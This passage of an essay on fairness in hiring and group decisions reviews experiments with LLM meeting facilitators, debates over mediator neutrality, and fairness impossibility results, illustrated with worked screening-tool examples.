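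Models have the advantage of being easy to test. An employer can run the same applications through a screening tool with and without names, occupation by occupation, and see whether the gap between groups grows or shrinks. Doing the same with recruiters takes a large trial, and they may behave better when they know someone is checking. The employer does need to know each applicant's group, at least in the test data, so it still has to collect that information even if it hides it from the tool.

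### Before the application and after the interview

Hiding who applicants are affects how other people judge them, but only until the decision-makers meet them. In Gothenburg, applicants of non-Western origin got more interviews but no detectable increase in job offers, possibly because the interviewers could see them. A text-based tool can keep identity hidden for longer. A team like Ruth's could vote without ever learning who Bear is, but most employers will eventually want to meet the person they are hiring.

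Hiding applicants' identities at the screening stage also comes too late for people who never apply. A job board can learn from past clicks to show engineering vacancies mostly to men, even if it has no record of anyone's sex, and an anonymous application form does not help a woman who never sees the vacancy. The biased pay advice also comes early. Antipov notes that an applicant may treat a model's figure as an objective estimate of her worth and ask for less at the interview. An employer cannot hide an applicant's sex from a chatbot she consults at home, but she can leave it out of her question.

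In the online experiment, aliases neither closed the gap in willingness to lead nor reduced the loss from self-exclusion. There was reason to think anonymity might encourage people to come forward, since the women in Zurich were reluctant to lead partly because they expected few votes.

Other changes to recruitment do seem to affect who applies. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* reports two field experiments on hiring in the technology sector, where using AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants in some cases. It improved both the supply of women applicants and how evaluators judged them. However, these effects came from using AI in recruitment, not from hiding names. Someone may still have to ask Ruth to stand, because an alias can protect her from her colleagues' assumptions only once she is a candidate.

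## The case for improving the discussion and leaving the verdict to people

Some people want an AI tool to improve how a group talks and to take no view on what the group decides. The tool might draw out a member who has said little, collect facts scattered through the chat, or slow down a group that is settling on someone too fast. For example, it can ask Ruth whether she would like to lead, but it would not tell anyone to vote for her.

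As with hiding names, nobody has to set a target share for women. The members also make the choice themselves, which fits the argument from self-government better than a recommendation does. The case rests on the idea that groups often choose badly because members don't share useful knowledge. If Ruth's colleagues heard that she had rescued a similar project last year, they might elect her without advice from a model.

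### What neutrality means for human mediators

Mediators, who help people settle disputes but cannot impose a settlement, have argued about this role for decades. The leading American code of practice is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. Under the code, the parties make free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. A mediator must be free of favouritism, and must withdraw if that becomes impossible. Mediators also have a duty to promote participation and a fair procedure, and they should look for ways to help someone who has difficulty taking part.

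An assistant that followed this code could call on Ruth because she had been silent for ten minutes, but not because she is a woman, since mediators should not show partiality based on personal characteristics.

Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, argues that mediators should be neutral as well as impartial. An impartial mediator applies the same rules to everyone, while a neutral one has no view on what the outcome should be. In Stulberg's example, a tenant stops paying rent because her landlord painted the walls white instead of the blue she asked for. A mediator who tells her she has no legal case and must pay is impartial, because any tenant in her position would hear the same thing, but is not neutral. A neutral mediator would look for terms both sides could accept, such as letting the tenant paint the walls blue if the landlord can later repaint them at the tenant's expense.

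Stulberg thinks impartiality is not enough because a rule can be applied impartially and still be unfair. By this standard, an assistant that always recommends the member with the best record is impartial but not neutral, and so is one that corrects for bias, however accurately.

Other mediators think staying neutral is not enough. Lawrence Susskind has argued since 1981 that mediators are responsible for making outcomes fair, as Mayer recounts in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality* (2012). Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution* (2025) warns that when one party has far more power, as in cases of domestic abuse, neutrality may legitimize the status quo.

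Working mediators are divided too. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 of them for *MedAIting with the Mediators*. One said that a mediator's job is not to decide. Another had stepped in when a husband wanted to leave his wife with nowhere to live, and kept trying to change his mind until the couple reached an agreement the mediator considered fair.

Researchers can put the same software facilitator into hundreds of groups and compare them with groups that had none. This shows what a facilitator changes, but it doesn't settle what a mediator owes the weaker party.

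### A hiring task with the evidence split among members

The best evidence that a facilitator can improve a decision without knowing the answer comes from Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They put 414 people into groups of three and asked each group to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on each of ten criteria, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most criteria.

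Everyone could see the ratings on four criteria. Each member could also see the ratings on two criteria that were hidden from the others. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best option becomes clear only when members pool what they know. The exceptional ratings looked like this:

| Who is looking | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
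| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member therefore began with a different favourite. After at least five minutes of text chat, members voted separately, and each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three picked A.

Some groups had no facilitator. Others had a shared one that posted to everyone, or a private one for each member. The facilitator, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, was given the names of the criteria but none of the ratings. It could post a summary of the ratings members had mentioned so far, a nudge inviting a quiet member to contribute, or a devil's advocate message arguing for a rival candidate when the group seemed to be settling on someone.

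A scoring system determined when the facilitator would intervene. After each new message, GPT-5 rated how helpful each kind of intervention would be, from 0 to 100. Its instructions defined 80 to 100 as a strong need, 60 to 70 as a moderate one and 40 to 50 as neutral. A summary scored higher when members were discussing several topics at once, and a nudge scored higher when someone had not spoken in the last eight to ten messages. A devil's advocate message scored higher when members agreed quickly without objections. An intervention scored lower if the facilitator had recently made one of the same kind.

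The facilitator acted only if the highest score was above 70. For example, if a summary scored 55, a nudge 82 and a devil's advocate message 40, GPT-5 would write a nudge of fewer than 75 words. If somebody posted while it was writing, the system discarded the draft and scored the conversation again. Córdova and colleagues chose the threshold using the scoring guide and some pilot conversations, so another value might work better.

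### What the facilitator improved

All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6 percent) without a facilitator and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) with one, whether shared or private. A difference this large would seldom arise by chance, but its true size is quite uncertain.

Groups with a shared facilitator brought up 2.3 of the six privately held ratings for the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Private facilitators had no clear effect on this number, but their groups spent less of the discussion repeating what everybody already knew. Groups with either kind of facilitator sent about 60 percent more messages agreeing on a candidate.

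This last effect matters because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous. Córdova and colleagues also report odds ratios for reaching a unanimous vote on any candidate, and from these it is possible to work out the number of groups that agreed on the wrong one:

| Facilitator | All three right | All three agreed on a wrong candidate | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
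| Private | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Among the groups that agreed, the share that chose the right candidate hardly changed, from 65 percent without a facilitator to about 70 percent with one. The main difference is that far fewer groups with a facilitator ended in a split vote. The additional agreement was mostly on the right candidate, so the facilitators did more than hurry people into agreeing. But the gain could be smaller for the many workplace teams that decide by majority, because in some of the split groups two members may already have backed the right candidate.

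The facilitator also did some of the participants' reasoning, even though it did not have the answer. Participants were supposed to identify the best candidate by counting exceptional ratings, and the facilitator's summaries included those counts. Once members had shared enough information, the summary nearly showed the answer. The shared facilitator's instructions also listed which member held which criteria, so it could direct each question to the right person. An assistant in Ruth's team would have neither advantage.

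The facilitators did not make participation more equal. Córdova and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality in how much each person wrote. The coefficient is 0 when everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group writes everything. It averaged about 0.19 and was similar in all conditions. These groups were already fairly balanced, so the nudges had little to fix. A team in which Martin writes ten times as much as Ruth would be a better test of whether a nudge can change who gets heard.

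The experiment also did not test group bias. The candidates were identified by letters and described by ratings, so nothing about them could trigger a preference for men. The result is good evidence that a facilitator can help strangers pool facts when there is a right answer, and failure to pool facts is one of the things that go wrong in hiring.

### Real donations without a right answer

Parisi and colleagues tested LLM facilitators on a question of values in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. The 879 participants helped divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members of a three-person group privately divided a budget among three of the charities, discussed the division by text for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more influence over the real payments.

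One study, with 204 people, gave the same short instructions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The other, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitator styles against having no facilitator. The summarizing facilitator recapped what members had said. The principles-based facilitator watched for specific failures, such as a group agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and tried to draw out the reasoning.

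Neither style significantly increased agreement. The median agreement score after discussion was already 91 out of 100 in the first round, which left little room for improvement. Everyone also had the same information about the charities, so there were no unshared facts to draw out. Parisi and colleagues suggested that facilitators might help more when members know different things, and the later hiring experiment is consistent with this.

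Participation was about as unequal with a facilitator as without one. The variance in the number of turns members took was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summarizing one and 2.1 with the principles-based one, and differences that small could easily be chance. The facilitators also wrote a lot. The summarizing one averaged 186 words per discussion, more than the three people's combined average of 128.

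Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and nearly 200 of them mentioned inclusion when they explained why. One said it made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because people credited the facilitator with a balance that the transcripts did not show.

The evidence for an illusion is mixed, however. When asked after each round whether they had felt heard, participants gave an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 with either style of facilitator and 4.5 without one. So participants mentioned feeling more included when they explained their preference, but their ratings of the discussions did not show it. Counting turns may also miss real improvements in inclusion. Ruth could speak as often as before and still be better included if somebody finally responded to her point. The safest conclusion is that customer satisfaction does not prove that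 a vendor's facilitator gives quiet people more of a say.

### Steering by summary

The facilitators had little effect on how much groups agreed, but they changed what some groups agreed on. The Global Fund for Women received a share 5.5 percentage points smaller with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points smaller with the summarizing one. Shifts tended to be larger for the charities where people's allocations varied most.

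After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues concluded that the facilitators were steering groups by repeating unusual proposals. Suppose two members want to give a charity 40 percent of the budget and the third wants to give it 10. If each has equal influence, the group should end up near the average of 30 percent. A facilitator then writes that the proposals so far are 40 percent and 10 percent, and asks whether the group can meet in the middle, which would be 25 percent. Although nobody has changed their mind, the third member's view now has half the weight instead of a third.

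This explains how a summary can influence a group, but not why the Global Fund for Women lost money on average. Repeating unusual proposals should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others. For the average to fall, either members made unusually low proposals for this charity more often than unusually high ones, or the facilitators were more likely to repeat the low ones. Only the second would be a bias in the model. The analysis was also exploratory and covered nine charities, so one result is weak evidence that a model is biased against women's causes in general.

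People may be less critical of a proposal when it comes from a facilitator. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* argues that parties rely more on what mediators tell them because mediators are neutral. One mediator told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about a case in which a settlement figure suggested by an AI system became an anchor and stalled the negotiation.

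A designer could limit this kind of steering by having the summary report how many people support each proposal, as in "Two of you suggest 40 percent and one suggests 10." But the same format could hurt Ruth. If only Priya supports her, a head count would make it obvious that Priya is alone, whereas a plain list would present Ruth and Martin as two serious options. The designer has to choose between protecting the majority from an eccentric proposal and making it easier for a lone dissenter to be taken seriously.

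### When an AI system speaks for a junior colleague

*Voice for the Voiceless* describes an experiment in helping such a dissenter. The researchers divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. Juniors expected a smaller reward than seniors, plus a bonus that depended on the seniors' opinion of their contribution, though everyone received the same amount in the end. Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to give a contract to. The researchers encouraged seniors to value stability and juniors to prefer a bolder choice, so the junior usually disagreed with everyone else.

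Each group made one decision without AI and the other with one of two systems based on GPT-4o. In half the groups, the system argued against the prevailing view after about every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The researchers hoped that this would let juniors disagree safely. The juniors gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

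| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

The system's counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and seem to have left them feeling less marginalized, but did not make them feel safer. One junior said the system's dissent meant they were no longer the only one who stood out. Contrary to what the researchers intended, rewording the juniors' own messages left them feeling less safe, more marginalized and less satisfied than with no AI at all.

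The interviews suggest why. Several seniors paid little attention to the system because it was not a person, so juniors saw the group ignore their opinions when the system presented them. Juniors also had to wait for the system's turn to speak, and by then the discussion had often moved on. Some worried that they would get no credit for points the system made for them, which mattered when the seniors were judging their contribution. Having the system present an argument hid the junior's low status, but the seniors took the system even less seriously than they took the juniors.

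Only 12 juniors used each system, so the exact ratings could easily differ in another sample. Their disagreement also came from an assigned role, so a woman whose colleagues doubt her because of her sex might react differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that speaking for people helps them.

The seniors mostly won, whatever the system did. Across all conditions, groups chose the stable option in 79 percent of the promotion decisions and 83 percent of the contract decisions. This may be fair, since three people outnumbered one and neither task had a right answer. But Ruth's team does have a best candidate. If a facilitator made her happier with the process while the team kept passing her over, it would have improved little besides her mood.

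### Whether a facilitator can be neutral

Mayer thinks a mediator can't be completely neutral, because anything they do or fail to do can affect the parties differently. Stopping one person from dominating helps the weaker party at the stronger one's expense, and staying out of it helps the stronger one. If an assistant invites Ruth to speak, it reduces Martin's influence, but if it keeps quiet, Martin keeps the advantage he gets from talking more. Mayer still thinks neutrality is worth aiming for.

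This argument defeats the claim that a facilitator can leave the outcome untouched, but not Stulberg's narrower demand that a mediator should have no preferred outcome. A rule such as "invite anyone who has not spoken in the last ten messages" favours quiet people, not Ruth in particular, and it would help Martin whenever he was the quiet one.

But most useful rules require judgment. In the hiring experiment, the score for a nudge depended partly on whether a member had contributed anything "substantive". If a model treats a hedged message as less substantive than a confident one, it may keep prompting Ruth in front of her colleagues after she has already made her point. It could also leave her suggestion out of a summary because she phrased it as a question. Even a facilitator without access to the right answer can have learned stereotypes about whose remarks are worth repeating.

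Attempts to help a weaker party can also look like favouritism. Mediation Magazine's *Mediation Standards of Conduct* notes that a mediator who protects the less powerful side may break a professional code by no longer appearing impartial. *Disputing Neutrality When Mediation Empowerment Is Perceived as Bias* analyses a hearing in which a party accused an experienced mediator of bias, and lists her use of empowerment among the possible triggers. Mayer says that mediators who notice their own sympathies sometimes overcompensate and do a disservice to the person they like.

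It also matters whom the facilitator works for. Under the *Model Standards*, the parties to a mediation can have a say in who mediates and can withdraw, whereas employees seldom choose their meeting software. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that an AI agent in a mediation would have to rank the wishes of the mediator, the parties, the host institution and the client who pays. A manager who buys a facilitator to shorten meetings may want fast agreement, even when the team would do better to keep arguing.

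A buyer can reasonably ask for no more than a facilitator with published rules and tested effects. The charity experiment shows one way to test those effects, which is to turn the facilitator on for randomly chosen groups and compare their decisions with those of the other groups. Another is to swap the names in a transcript and see whether the facilitator changes its summary or nudges different people. A tool could pass both tests and still favour talkative people over quiet ones, but the team would at least know the tool's rules and how it did on the tests.

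### Whether better discussion reduces group bias

None of these three experiments shows that a facilitator reduces group bias, because group bias had little chance to appear in any of them. The hiring candidates were identified by letters, the people dividing the donations used animal aliases, and the juniors had low status because of a role the researchers assigned them. Whether better discussion would help Ruth depends on why her colleagues underrate her.

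A better discussion should help most if Ruth's colleagues are filling gaps in their knowledge with beliefs about women in general. In the earlier hiring example, an employer with different beliefs about two groups gave one applicant an 80 percent chance of being qualified and another a 63 percent chance, though both had the same test result. Suppose Ruth's colleagues have heard one equally favorable fact about each person and put Martin's chance at 80 percent and Ruth's at 63. If the discussion brings out a second, independent fact of the same strength about each, the estimates rise to 94 and 87 percent. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 7, whether or not the belief about women was correct.

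This only works if the group hears as much about Ruth as about Martin and gives it the same weight. Members who expect Martin to lead may remember more of his successes, or put Ruth's down to luck. A facilitator that just asks for more information could then increase Martin's advantage. Asking for the same kinds of evidence about each candidate would be safer.

Discussion can do little about dislike. If Tom would rather not work under a woman, hearing more about Ruth's achievements gives him no reason to change his vote, though having to explain it might embarrass him into doing so. In the leadership experiment, groups talked before voting and still elected men 65 percent of the time when names were visible, so ordinary conversation is not enough to overcome bias.

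Some of that bias may come from voters trying to guess whom the others will support. A facilitator could address this by holding an anonymous straw poll before the election. If three members privately prefer Ruth but each expects the others to back Martin, the poll would reveal her support. The poll wouldn't help if most members themselves prefer Martin. The facilitator could also ask every member in private whether they would be willing to lead. This might reduce the loss from members ruling themselves out, which remained even when they used aliases.

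Researchers could test these ideas by repeating the Lost at Sea elections with names visible and a facilitator in half the groups. By the standard formula, they would need about 370 groups with a facilitator and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of male leaders from 65 to 55 percent. At four people per group, that is nearly 3,000 participants, about four times as many as in the original experiment. A much smaller trial could easily miss a real effect of that size.

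## What counts as bias when groups' records differ

In Lost at Sea, men and women scored about equally on the leader's task when judged against survival experts' answers, so the surplus of male leaders counted as group bias. Employers have no such standard and rely on test results, performance ratings and managers' opinions. If these records show more qualified people in one group than in another, the groups may really differ, or the records may be inaccurate for one group. People who agree about what fairness requires can still disagree about whether a tool should copy the records or correct them, because they disagree about which explanation is right.

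### Two assumptions about the record

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the quality a decision should be based on from the evidence people have of it. In one of its hiring examples, the quality is knowledge of the job and the evidence is years of experience. Nobody can observe the quality directly, so anyone who calls a decision fair has to assume something about how well the evidence reflects that quality.

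One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the record shows people roughly as they are. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same spread of ability, so any large difference in their records comes from how the records were produced. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students.

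If ratings are an accurate record of quality, a tool should treat people with similar ratings similarly. It may then select more people from one group, but that isn't group bias, because the difference in selection reflects a difference in quality. This argument supports copying the ratings, but not copying recruiters who pass over highly rated women. If the groups are equal in quality but rated differently, a tool that copies the ratings passes on a bias, and the designer has a reason to correct it.

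Equalizing outcomes fails if the record is accurate, and copying the record fails if the groups are equally good at the task. Friedler and colleagues show that if the groups differ somewhat and the record exaggerates the difference, equalizing outcomes discriminates against the group that is better at the task, while copying the record discriminates against the other group.

Some people accept "we're all equal" as a moral rule rather than a fact. They may agree that the groups' skills differ but think applicants should not be penalized for causes outside their control, such as bad schools. The right assumption also depends on the job. In Hellman's example, Aliyah went to an underfunded school. Her record may accurately reflect her current skills but be a poor guide to what she could learn in six months. An employer who needs those skills immediately could therefore reasonably read her record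 differently from one choosing trainees.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) accepts the two assumptions but disputes the common conclusion that trusting the record means judging fairness person by person and distrusting it means comparing groups. Someone who trusts the record can still compare groups by checking that a given score is equally reliable in each, and someone who distrusts it can still compare individuals by treating two people with different scores as equally able because the lower scorer belongs to a group for whom high scores are harder to get.

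### One tool judged by four measures

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the record shows 60 qualified people in group A and 30 in group B. A screening tool selects 80 percent of the qualified people in each group, which is 48 from A and 24 from B. It also selects 12 unqualified people from A and 6 from B, bringing the totals to 60 and 30. In both groups, 80 percent of the people it selects are qualified.

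The tool looks fair by two measures, because qualified applicants have the same chance of passing in either group and a recruiter can trust its recommendations equally for both. But it passes 12 of A's 40 unqualified applicants (30 percent) and only 6 of B's 70 (about 9 percent). It also selects people from B at half the rate of people from A, well below the four-fifths threshold.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the identity that connects these numbers. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that is qualified. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who get selected:

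false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of qualified people found

For A, this is 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 0.30. For B, it is 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.09. A tool with 80 percent precision selects one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. B has fewer qualified people to select, so the tool also selects fewer unqualified people from B, and it does so from a larger number of them.

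Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so ratings that were equally reliable for both groups had to produce different error rates.

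A designer who wants to equalize the hiring tool's errors has to give up something else:

- To lower A's false positive rate to B's without changing the precision, the tool could find only about 14 of A's 60 qualified people.
- To raise B's false positive rate to A's while still finding 24 qualified people, the tool would pass 21 unqualified people from B. Only 53 percent of its selections from B would then be qualified.
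- To select 60 people from each group, it would have to take at least 30 unqualified people from B.

For risk ratings, Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ between groups may sometimes be the best choice. A designer can do this by setting a different cutoff for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule for equalizing selection rates, or one kind of error, always uses separate cutoffs for each group. Like re-ranking, such a rule requires knowing each applicant's group.

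### Why no tool can pass every test

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The result concerns three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for unqualified people.

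A little algebra shows why these conflict. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so:

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

This rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). In group A, x must be 1.5 times (1 − y), and in group B about 0.43 times (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool never makes a mistake. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The result also applies to a recruiter who scores applicants by hand.

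In practice the conflict may be mild. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets, in which researchers found many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting measures. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The results are compatible because coming close still allows a small gap, and many real cases are less extreme than the hiring example. In that example, the false positive rates differ by 21 percentage points. They would differ by about 7 points if the base rates were 50 and 40 percent, and by about 5 if the base rates stayed the same but the tool was 95 percent right on both counts.

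Two papers extend the theorem. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, when a model's scores are calibrated overall, a weighted sum of its fairness violations equals a "total unfairness budget", so reducing one violation increases another if the budget stays the same. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of fairness criteria. It is also relevant to hiding identity, because it shows that when base rates differ, removing all group information from the inputs, both overall and among the qualified and the unqualified separately, removes everything that predicts who is qualified.

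Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their behaviour to how an algorithm will classify them. If people in group B expect the tool to reject them, fewer may train, and the tool then helps produce the low base rate that seems to justify its choices. An employer that gave them better reasons to train could reduce the conflict between fairness criteria instead of just choosing which one to satisfy.

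None of this makes the 30 and 9 percent false positive rates evidence of bias. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false positive rates usually differ between groups when base rates do, even if the predictions are good. The rates also depend on who applies. If 40 more obviously unqualified people from A applied and the tool rejected them all, A's rate would fall from 30 to 15 percent, even though the tool treated the original applicants the same way.

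### The same tool when the record is wrong

Now suppose that B really has 60 qualified people, but past managers rated half of them as unqualified. The tool selects the same 30 people as before, 6 of whom are recorded as unqualified. If the tool cannot distinguish the 30 misrated people from the others recorded as unqualified, two or three of those 6 are probably qualified.

| | Group A | Group B, if the record is right | Group B, if the record hid half |
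|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Applicants selected | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) | about 27 (44%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 70 (9%) | about 3 of 40 (9%) |
| Share of selections who are qualified | 80% | 80% | about 89% |

The tool seemed to give qualified people an equal chance, but it misses more than half of those in B. Even if all 6 doubtful selections were qualified, it would find only half of the qualified people in B. The employer wouldn't notice, because its own figures would still show 80 percent for both groups.

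If the base rates are really equal, the theorems no longer prevent a tool from passing every test. A good enough tool could do so by selecting 48 qualified and 12 unqualified people from each group. But a designer who knows that the record missed 30 qualified people in B still doesn't know who they are. Suppose the designer selects equal numbers from each group by choosing 30 more people at random from the 70 that the tool rejected in B. About 14 of them will be qualified, so the tool now finds about 41 of B's 60 qualified people, still fewer than the 48 it finds in A. If the record was right, the same correction adds only about 3 qualified people and 27 unqualified ones.

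Public opinion will not settle which assumption to make, because it depends on the same figures. In the experiment reported in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), when participants had no information about the groups' performance, or when performance was equal, they consistently preferred models that treated the groups identically. Information that performance differed strongly influenced what they considered fair. An employer that published the 60 and the 30 might therefore persuade people that its tool was fair, even if its managers had invented the difference.

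### Measures that preserve inequality in the record

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, give a test for whether a fairness measure depends on the record. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduces its training labels without error is certain to satisfy it. They call all other measures "bias transforming".

In the example, a tool that copies the record perfectly selects exactly the 60 people in A and the 30 in B recorded as qualified. Measured against the record, it makes no mistakes in either group, so it satisfies every measure that compares errors, precision or calibration. It fails the test of equal selection rates, which is a bias-transforming measure. If another 30 people in B were qualified but recorded as unqualified, the tool would reject all of them and still pass the other tests. The exception for perfect prediction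 in the impossibility theorems therefore offers little reassurance when the rating being predicted is biased.

Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of 20 fairness measures from a 2018 review as bias preserving, though two of these qualify only if the model can predict perfectly without using the protected trait. Bias-preserving measures can detect new errors that a tool adds to the record, but not faults already in it. Even a label that looks objective may have such a fault. For example, an employer could train its tool on who passed probation instead of on who got hired, but some people fail probation because their colleagues are hostile.

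Following past records faithfully can be unfair to individuals, as happened with England's school grades in 2020. When the pandemic stopped exams, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted pupils' grades to their school's past results. A strong pupil could get a lower grade than she deserved because earlier pupils at her school had done badly. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as its designers intended.

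The name "bias preserving" can mislead, because these measures preserve any difference in the record, including an accurate one. Wachter and colleagues warn that a bias-transforming measure such as equal lending rates could give loans to people who cannot repay them, and the resulting bankruptcies would deepen the inequality. A milder version requires equal selection rates only among people who match on a chosen factor, such as experience, but a developer might choose a factor that makes the tool look good. Wachter and colleagues want developers to publish their choice so that others can dispute it.

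### Copying an ideal world's outcomes

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object to treating every gap between the actual world and an ideal one as something to close without asking what caused the gap or what closing it will do. Political philosophers call this kind of reasoning ideal theory. A designer would be using it if they argued that a tool should produce equal hiring rates now because a just world would have them.

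In one example, a model had to admit men and women to a graduate programme in computer science at equal rates without using gender. It could do so only by favouring applicants whose files suggested they were women, so it gave weight to their subfield. It favoured applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women had chosen, over applicants in machine learning. The overall rates became equal, but the model penalized women in the subfields with the fewest women.

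The same objection applies to hiding identity. Fazelpour and Lipton draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to argue that even if an ideal society would ignore race, ignoring race today wouldn't necessarily bring that society closer. If racial discrimination has already harmed people, a race-blind rule may leave that harm in place.

A parity measure can also miss wrongs that don't depend on comparisons between groups. A judge who denies parole to everyone, regardless of the facts, treats all groups equally but still wrongs many people. Fazelpour and Lipton worry that companies will use parity scores to certify that their systems are fair. They cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on one such measure.

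They also find the impossibility theorems less discouraging than some people do. An employer controls whom it selects, but not the schools and earlier employers that shaped its applicants. The theorems show that it can't remove every disparity through its selections alone. If group B has only 30 qualified people because its schools are poor, a training programme might teach more of its members the missing skills, but a lower cutoff won't.

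This is a strong objection to making equal rates an automatic target, but a much weaker one to correcting a fault whose cause the employer has found. If managers underrated half of B's qualified people, changing the ratings addresses that injustice directly, and waiting for a full account of society's inequalities would leave 30 qualified people without a fair chance. Fazelpour and Lipton themselves regard parity measures as useful warnings that something needs investigating.

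### Finding out which assumption holds

An employer can test its raters directly with an audit study, in which applications differ only in the applicant's apparent group. Any consistent difference in the ratings then comes from the raters.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tested some common corrections on data from a large audit study of age discrimination in hiring. Equalizing the groups' base rates in the data seemed to produce parity by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when the researchers measured it properly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that in some conditions the direction of the measured discrimination reversed. A correction tested only against biased labels can appear to work and still leave applicants worse off than the employer thinks.

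Another check is to compare people who meet the same explicit criteria. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, did this with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. With the programme's staff, they wrote a rubric of 396 criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and had language models apply it. Among applicants with similar rubric results, the officers scored men 0.17 points higher than women, a difference that could be due to chance. This is moderate evidence that the officers were fair, but it can't reveal bias in the grades and reference letters to which the rubric was applied.

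A biased model is poor evidence that the record it was trained on is biased. When Isley and colleagues trained an ordinary text model on the officers' scores, it favoured applications altered to look as if they came from women, although they found no sign that the officers favoured women. Isley and colleagues suggest that the model lacked some relevant information and used gender as a substitute for it. They think the same could have happened with Amazon's abandoned hiring program, whose bias Morewedge and others have blamed on the company's managers.

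They then added a known bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's. At the largest setting, an average of 2.5 points each way, the text model put almost no women in the top fifth, and the true quality of the applicants it put there fell. Models that used only the rubric chose a better and more balanced group at every setting, without assuming that men and women were equally qualified. The rubric worked less well when the added bias rewarded degrees in economics, business and engineering, because the applicant's degree was one of its criteria. Writing a rubric also takes experts a lot of time.

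The most direct test is to give some rejected people a chance. Wachter and colleagues think that accepting applicants at random would often be the only way to know whether a tool meets an error-based measure, though they doubt that banks, for example, would lend at random. A cheaper option for an employer would be, for example, to pay 20 randomly chosen rejected applicants from each group to complete a short piece of real work, and have someone mark it without knowing who did it.

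In the example, the two assumptions lead to very different predictions. If the record is right, about 2 of the 20 people from B should do well, because only 6 of the 70 rejected people are qualified. If the record left out half of B's qualified people, about 10 should do well. About 6 of the 20 from A should do well in either case, so the employer can use A's results to check the difficulty of the task. If 5 people from B do well, the true number of qualified people in B is probably in the 40s and neither assumption is right, though a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error.

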